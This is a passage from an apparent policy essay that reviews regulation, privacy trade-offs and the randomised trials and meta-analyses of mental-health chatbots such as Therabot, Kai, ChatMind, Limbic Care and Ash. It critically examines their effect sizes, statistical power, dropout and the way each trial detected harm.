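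California has gone further for children with a second law, SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies that let children use their chatbots will have to assess the risks before releasing a new or "substantially modified" one (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most of the duties start in July 2027. The risk assessment requirement resembles the triggers proposed above, and a cautious maker would treat a new model as a substantial modification.

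The law may also create a channel for reporting individual incidents. The July version of California's SB 1119 would require the state's Attorney General to set up a public reporting system by January 2028 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). A California Senate press release also lists an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the Attorney General. More rules are likely, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

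Without waiting for any of this, a maker can give relatives and clinicians an address for reporting harm, investigate each report within days, and publish the totals. Anthropic has a procedure for concerns that users or other people raise.

### What monitoring costs users

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and every method described here exposes some of that. In the example above, the software wrongly flagged about 1,000 people in a million. If staff read every flagged conversation, they would read those people's private thoughts without helping them. A teenager who knows that the company may alert her parents could also stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, which would improve the company's figures without making her any safer.

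Deleting conversations protects users' privacy but also destroys evidence of harm. The July version of California's bill would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. Without that agreement, if a child came to harm after months of use, investigators would have only the last two days of messages. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but someone could steal the children's private messages or demand them in court.

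Some monitoring requires storing little data. Software can count harmful replies and missed signs of crisis before it deletes a conversation, and store only the totals for each model version. Anthropic has used Clio, an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy, to study emotional conversations. It has also built tests from conversations that users chose to send in through a feedback button. These users are not typical, but their conversations are good material for scripted tests.

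For anything more intrusive, a maker should ask separately for permission to send questionnaires, read transcripts and link health records, and let people refuse all three and still use the tool. Many will refuse linkage, but if one user in twenty agrees, a tool with a million users has 50,000 people to randomise, 25,000 per group. That is enough to detect an increase in self-harm as large as SPOT's in people at similar risk, but less than half the number needed to detect the rise from 0.3% to 0.4% among ordinary users. The maker should then publish the smallest increase it could have detected, and should not link records without permission to make up the shortfall.

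## How the chatbot trials so far meet these requirements

Of the five language-model chatbots in the table below, Kai has the strongest evidence for a wellbeing claim. Students offered it for 12 weeks finished with higher wellbeing than students who were on a waiting list or went to group therapy. But the lead researcher is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, human staff backed up the chatbot, and nobody compared it with usual care. The other four studies support narrower claims.

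| | Therabot | Kai | ChatMind | Limbic Care | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Waiting list | Group therapy; waiting list | ChatGPT; no intervention | PDF workbook | Nothing |
| People | 210 | 995 | 147 | 540 | 305 |
| Length | 4 weeks with daily prompts, 4 without | 12 weeks, then 3 months of follow-up | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks, with a last questionnaire in week 10 |
| Who took part | Adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | Students with mild to moderate distress | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | Adults with symptoms, not in therapy and reporting no risk of self-harm | Adults with symptoms, but no psychosis or active suicidal thoughts |
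| Human oversight | Clinicians supervised every reply | Support team on duty day and night | None; the app gave helpline numbers | Researchers checked weekly reports of problems | Clinicians reviewed flagged sessions |
| Harm | Few unsafe messages or replies | No serious adverse effects reported | No adverse events reported | 37% with the app and 38% with the workbook reported a problem | 5 of 218 people deteriorated on the PHQ-9 |
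| Strongest claim supported | Better than waiting, under clinicians' supervision | Higher wellbeing after 12 weeks than waiting, in students | Possibly fewer depressive symptoms after 3 weeks than with no intervention | People use it more than a workbook, with similar results | Users who kept answering felt better than when they joined |

None of the four trials with a control group had enough participants for the standard 80% power to detect an effect size of 0.2, the expected benefit of an unguided tool over usual care. Even with no dropouts, power would have been about 73% for Kai, 63% for Limbic Care, 30% for Therabot and 15% for ChatMind.

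### Better than waiting

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They recruited 210 adults through Meta advertisements and gave the chatbot to 106 of them, who used it for six hours on average. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that symptoms fell by 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with generalised anxiety disorder, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of eating disorders.

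Those percentages are only before-and-after changes among Therabot users. Compared with the waiting list, Therabot had effect sizes from 0.63 to 0.90, according to the summary in *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues, 2026). Older unguided programs had effect sizes of about 0.4 against a waiting list, and therapies with human support about 0.95, so Therabot did roughly as well as the human-supported therapies.

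There is reason to expect less from a released version, because clinicians supervised the chatbot throughout the trial and an app in a store would not have that supervision. The trial could also have exaggerated a benefit or missed a modest one, because it split its participants across three conditions, with an average of 35 people per group in each. With groups that small, an effect has to reach about 0.47 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

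Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. Nobody in the trial received that therapy, so the comparison relies on studies of other patients. Michael Heinz, the first author, is more cautious about release. He told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

Kai also beat a waiting list in a 2025 randomised trial of 995 Israeli university students, reported by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. Kai works inside ordinary messaging apps, remembers earlier conversations, checks in with users unprompted and offers short exercises. Students offered it finished 9.2 points above the waiting list on the WHO-5 (interval 6.1 to 12.2). If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 and the waiting group's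 average stays level, about 17 more students in every 100 would gain at least 10 points, which is a substantial benefit.

Kai was no more effective for depression than older unguided web programs. Its users finished 2.0 PHQ-9 points better than the waiting list, compared with 2.5 points for the older programs. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between Kai users and the waiting list.

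The trial had five primary outcomes instead of one, but the wellbeing result is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would remain significant after correcting for all ten comparisons. Students' expectations are a bigger problem, because those on the waiting list knew they had not received the chatbot, and every outcome was measured by a questionnaire that students filled in themselves.

The ChatMind trial by Kuta and colleagues lasted only three weeks. Its control group only filled in questionnaires, but was effectively a waiting list because the researchers had promised everyone free access to the app afterwards. PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than in the control group. About a quarter of this difference arose because the control group's scores worsened.

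The depression result is also fragile. Kuta and colleagues registered eight predictions that ChatMind would do better, four against each comparison group, and tested each in that direction only. After correction for eight tests, the p-value for depression was 0.046, just under the 0.05 threshold. The usual test, which checks for a difference in either direction, would have roughly doubled it to 0.09. On the WHO-5, ChatMind's advantage over no intervention was 0.12 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance, so its maker has no basis for a wellbeing claim.

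### Better than a real alternative

Kai's trial is the only one of the five that compared a chatbot with human treatment. Licensed psychologists led weekly 90-minute group sessions for 12 weeks, covering coping strategies similar to Kai's. Students offered Kai finished 2.2 points lower than the therapy group on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. They also finished 2.2 points lower than the waiting-list group, so group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. The comparison with therapy is therefore no stronger evidence for Kai than the comparison with the waiting list.

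Anat Shoshani, the lead researcher, suggested in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* that a weekly group may not have been enough during a long period of national stress. That is plausible, and if so, the result might not hold in calmer times. Depression did not differ between Kai and group therapy after statistical adjustment.

The wellbeing comparison is more convincing because group therapy probably helped a little. The therapy group seems to have scored about 3 points above the waiting list on the WHO-5, and Kai's users scored 5.7 points above the therapy group. However, students who had hoped for a chatbot may have rated group therapy harshly.

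One of the reported figures needs explaining before anyone advertises it. HCPLive reports that among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 58% of those offered Kai fell below the clinical threshold, compared with 14% in group therapy and 10% on the waiting list. An average difference of two points would rarely produce a gap that wide. If final scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, Kai would have had to lower these students' anxiety scores by about 6 points more than waiting did. Either Kai helped these students far more than the others, or their scores were bunched near the threshold, where a small change moves many people across it.

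The ChatMind trial compared the app with a real alternative, ChatGPT. Participants in the ChatGPT group were asked to talk to it three times a week for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them. Their PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.5 points more than with no intervention, almost as much as with ChatMind. Their WHO-5 advantage over no intervention was 0.20, slightly larger than ChatMind's. The difference between the two chatbots on the PHQ-9 was 0.03 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour, with an interval from 0.46 in its favour to 0.39 against. That interval is too wide to show that they are equally good, but the result gives buyers a reason to ask what a specialist app adds to a chatbot they already have.

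People were also more likely to complete all nine sessions with the general chatbot, ChatGPT (62%), than with ChatMind (39%), but the researchers measured completion differently in each group. ChatMind's software counted the sessions people had started, while ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done their conversations. Kuta and colleagues think ChatMind's promo code and more rigid format put some people off.

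There is far less evidence that general chatbots improve wellbeing lastingly. The ChatGPT group in this trial stopped after three weeks, and the four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users had no group without a chatbot. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 studies of general models for use in clinics, of which 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 used existing records and only 7 followed events as they happened.

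In the Limbic Care trial, depression scores fell by 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the PDF workbook, while anxiety scores fell by 2.7 with the app and 3.5 with the workbook. The app did not do better overall. This was the most demanding of the five comparisons because the workbook contained the same exercises.

The company's researchers nevertheless conclude that the app improves outcomes through personalisation, based on the 30% of app users who completed at least one guided session. Users who did more of these sessions improved more in anxiety and daily functioning, but they chose to do more and may already have been recovering. When the researchers compared session users with people who had read a fair part of the workbook, session users did better on one of four measures (p = 0.033). This is weak evidence, given the number of measures tested. The measure covers how much symptoms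 interfere with work, home, social life and relationships, though the paper describes it as a wellbeing scale.

After randomisation, the researchers also removed twelve people in the workbook group who had found Limbic Care in an app store and used it. They removed another nine, five with the app and four with the workbook, because their scores had changed by an extreme amount. Removing so few people can hardly change an average, but those nine could include people who became much worse, and a safety analysis needs to count them.

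### Ash, with no comparison

Hull and colleagues recruited users of Ash through advertisements and followed them for ten weeks. Two of the four researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations. In pooled trials, control groups improve by about 0.55 standard deviations after 9 to 24 weeks, so perhaps 0.4 standard deviations of the drop could be due to Ash, assuming its users were like trial participants.

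The 305 people in the Ash study were not representative of the app's users, because of how the researchers chose them. Of 1,808 user records, the researchers excluded 563 as possibly fraudulent, 344 whose owners declined and 56 with technical problems. Another 540 did not meet the entry criteria. One criterion was a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, and people selected for a high score tend to score lower next time whatever they do. Another was completing at least one follow-up questionnaire, so someone who tried Ash, felt worse and deleted it in the first fortnight could not appear in the results.

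The paper also exists in two versions. One classifies 57% of 299 users as non-responders, and the other classifies 48% of 305. Six extra users cannot explain a drop from roughly 170 non-responders to 147, so the labels depend on how the researchers sorted people into groups. A maker should not use these labels to advertise the share of users who "responded".

Hull and colleagues describe the deterioration rate as lower than the 12% reported for waiting lists. Of the 218 people who had answered by week six, 5 (2.3%) had deteriorated on the PHQ-9, but another 87 had not answered. If 13 of those 87 had deteriorated, about 15%, the overall rate would match the 5.8% in older unguided programs. The 2.3% figure is therefore compatible with an ordinary rate of harm.

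The paper's check for missed crises is better than most, and few consumer chatbot companies could give buyers a similar estimate of how many crises their software misses. Software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for risk, and clinicians agreed with every flag. They then read a random sample of 1,200 sessions for crises the software had missed and found none. The true rate of missed crises could still be as high as about 0.25% of sessions, or about 19 sessions, so the software may have caught as few as four in five.

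The researchers also tested Ash on ten written scenarios involving delusions, suicidal thoughts, mania and similar problems, generating 100 replies to each. Ash replied suitably 87.7% of the time, about as often as human therapists had in earlier work with the same test. This rate was measured before a second layer of software decided which replies to block.

### The people behind the chatbots

People monitored some of these chatbots during the trials, whereas a downloaded one would work alone. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of how such studies handled risk, shows that the best-known trial, of Therabot, was also the most closely supervised. The review reports that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies and stepped in when it produced something inappropriate, such as medical advice. Human moderators also read conversations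 with Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, and reviewed content that the software had flagged. Most of the other studies in the review reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot.

Kai falls in between because its software alerts a round-the-clock human support team when it detects acute distress. In *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026), Shoshani said that effective digital support needs constant monitoring by clinical professionals. The trial's safety results apply only to tools with a team like Kai's.

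Reviewing safety alerts can take a lot of staff time. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot without a control group in which 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met the team's preset criteria for contacting the participant. If 8% of 100,000 customers triggered alerts, there would be at least 8,000 to review, which is probably too many for a small company's staff.

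The trials also excluded many vulnerable people. Limbic Care's researchers excluded anyone who reported a risk of self-harm, and Ash's excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress. The few safety problems reported therefore come from trials of people at lower risk, who were often monitored by staff.

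The methods for detecting harm differed even more. The best was in Limbic Care's trial, where researchers asked everyone in both groups each week whether anything had gone wrong with their physical or mental health. The rates of reported problems were 37.0% with the app and 38.2% with the workbook. A rough interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points fewer with the app to 7 more, so the trial can rule out a large increase in problems but not a moderate one. According to the ChatMind paper, no adverse events were reported, but the paper doesn't describe any question that would have revealed them. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports no serious adverse effects for Kai.

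Kai's trial found a possible sign that users might delay seeking care. According to Dolan, students who used the chatbot became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy, though they may simply have felt better. In the Limbic Care study, by contrast, users who completed guided sessions became more inclined to see a therapist, although the difference from the workbook group was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Both studies measured only intentions.

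Dropout was moderate in one trial and serious in others. In the Limbic Care trial, 83% of each group stayed to week six, helped by payments for answering questionnaires. In the Kai trial, 61% of users were still active after 12 weeks, but a significant number of participants had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up. Those who did respond still showed wellbeing gains. The ChatMind paper reports in its text that 92 of 147 people completed the final questionnaire, but its table of participants lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71. By the table, two thirds of the ChatMind group dropped out, compared with fewer than half of the ChatGPT and control groups. Such uneven dropout could create or hide an effect of the size the trial found.

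### What the pooled analyses add

Three recent meta-analyses agree fairly well on depression and disagree on anxiety. In the table, a positive number favours the chatbot.

| Review | Chatbots | Trials or studies | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Generative | 14 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| Du and colleagues | Language-model | 6 | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
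| Du and colleagues | Scripted | 9 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Yuan and colleagues | CBT, mostly scripted | 10 | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled every kind of negative mental health outcome and found an average effect of 0.30, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.004 to 0.59). The prediction interval runs from −0.85 to 1.67, so the next chatbot could help a lot, have no effect or do considerable harm.

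The range is so wide partly because the trials have little in common. Two of the 14 measured anxiety in people using chatbots to practise spoken English. Two more used ChatGPT to give patients information before surgery. In another, people chatted with the companion app Replika for 20 minutes. At least four of the 14 were published in 2022 or earlier, so they tested software older than today's language models. The maker of a self-help tool can learn little from an average of all their results.

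Zhang and colleagues report 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes they list for the 14 trials add up to only 2,375. The larger figure probably counts people again for each outcome reported. The Limbic Care trial had 540 of the 2,375 participants. None of the trials had a low risk of bias, and five had a high risk.

Du and colleagues compared chatbots that use language models with scripted ones. They estimated larger benefits for the language models on both depression and anxiety, but the depression estimate is based on three studies and the anxiety estimate on five. With so few studies, the intervals range from clear harm to very large benefit. In direct comparisons, neither difference between the two kinds of chatbot was statistically significant.

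*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) has the most recent search, updated in August 2026. Eight of its ten trials tested scripted chatbots, so its result is mainly evidence about an older technology. The two generative trials, of the Chinese chatbots XiaoE and Emohaa, are also in Zhang and colleagues' pool. The review does not include Therabot or Kai. The other two reviews finished searching before Kai's results appeared, so they could not include it.

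The near-zero result for anxiety is the firmest finding in the table because the eight trials behind it agreed closely. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the most effective exercises for anxiety involve facing what one fears, and only one of the ten trials included them. Chatbots mostly teach people to question their thoughts and plan activities, which suits depression better. Kai's 2.2-point advantage on the GAD-7 and the larger figures for generative chatbots suggest that newer tools may do better, but these come from comparisons with a waiting list or from a few very different studies.

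In the review, CBT chatbots beat books by 0.53 on depression, waiting lists by 0.19 and usual care by 0.09. This order is unexpected, because a book should help more than waiting. Trial size is a better explanation than the type of comparison. The five trials with books had 41 to 84 participants each, and four recruited students or other young adults. The waiting-list group includes a trial in Malawi with 487 people, which found an effect of only 0.07. Small trials that find nothing often go unpublished, and a statistical check found signs of this pattern in the review's depression results. The true average effect is therefore probably below 0.40.

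### Two readings of the early results

Optimists can argue that earlier unguided programs lost people because nobody responded to them, and that chatbots partly solve this by answering every message. Kai's users still engaged about three days a week, and rated it as highly as the group therapists for warmth and competence. Those who felt a stronger bond with it used it more and improved more. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, chatbots built mainly for company or emotional support had an effect of 0.77, while those built for a particular task had almost none. ChatGPT, which had no therapeutic program, did about as well as an app that had one.

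Each of these points has a weakness. People may like whatever tool they are using because they are getting better. The split between social and task-based chatbots compares emotional support with things like surgical information, which few people would expect to treat depression. Limbic Care's data are also evidence against the idea. Its open conversation feature was the most popular, used by 82% of people with the app, but using it more was not associated with greater improvement.

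A sceptic could argue that the early effects reflect weak comparators and short follow-up. Compared with people on a waiting list, PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.0 points more with Kai, 2.5 with ChatGPT and 2.7 with ChatMind. The figure for earlier web courses, which had no conversation, was 2.5. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that Woebot, a scripted chatbot, had an effect size of 0.44 on depression against an information-only control group in its 2017 trial. Pooled estimates for language models are now about the same. In the Limbic Care trial, where the control group got the same exercises on paper, the advantage disappeared.

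The sceptic's account fits the depression results better, but it explains Kai's wellbeing result less well. That result came after 12 weeks in a large trial, and it held against both a therapy group and a waiting list. Disappointed expectations could explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all. An independent team should repeat the trial with usual care as the comparison. Until then, it is reasonable to treat 0.2 as the expected benefit of a new chatbot and Kai as a possible exception.

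Researchers could also test directly whether free conversation adds anything by giving two groups the same program, with and without a language model. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial of two such versions built by Woebot's developers. In it, 81 adults used a version with generative AI and 79 used the scripted one. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which. This design avoids disappointing the control group with a PDF. But the trial lasted only two weeks, with no follow-up, and 160 people are far too few. If the gap in depression is the 0.1 that Du and colleagues estimate, detecting it would take about 1,740 people in each group.
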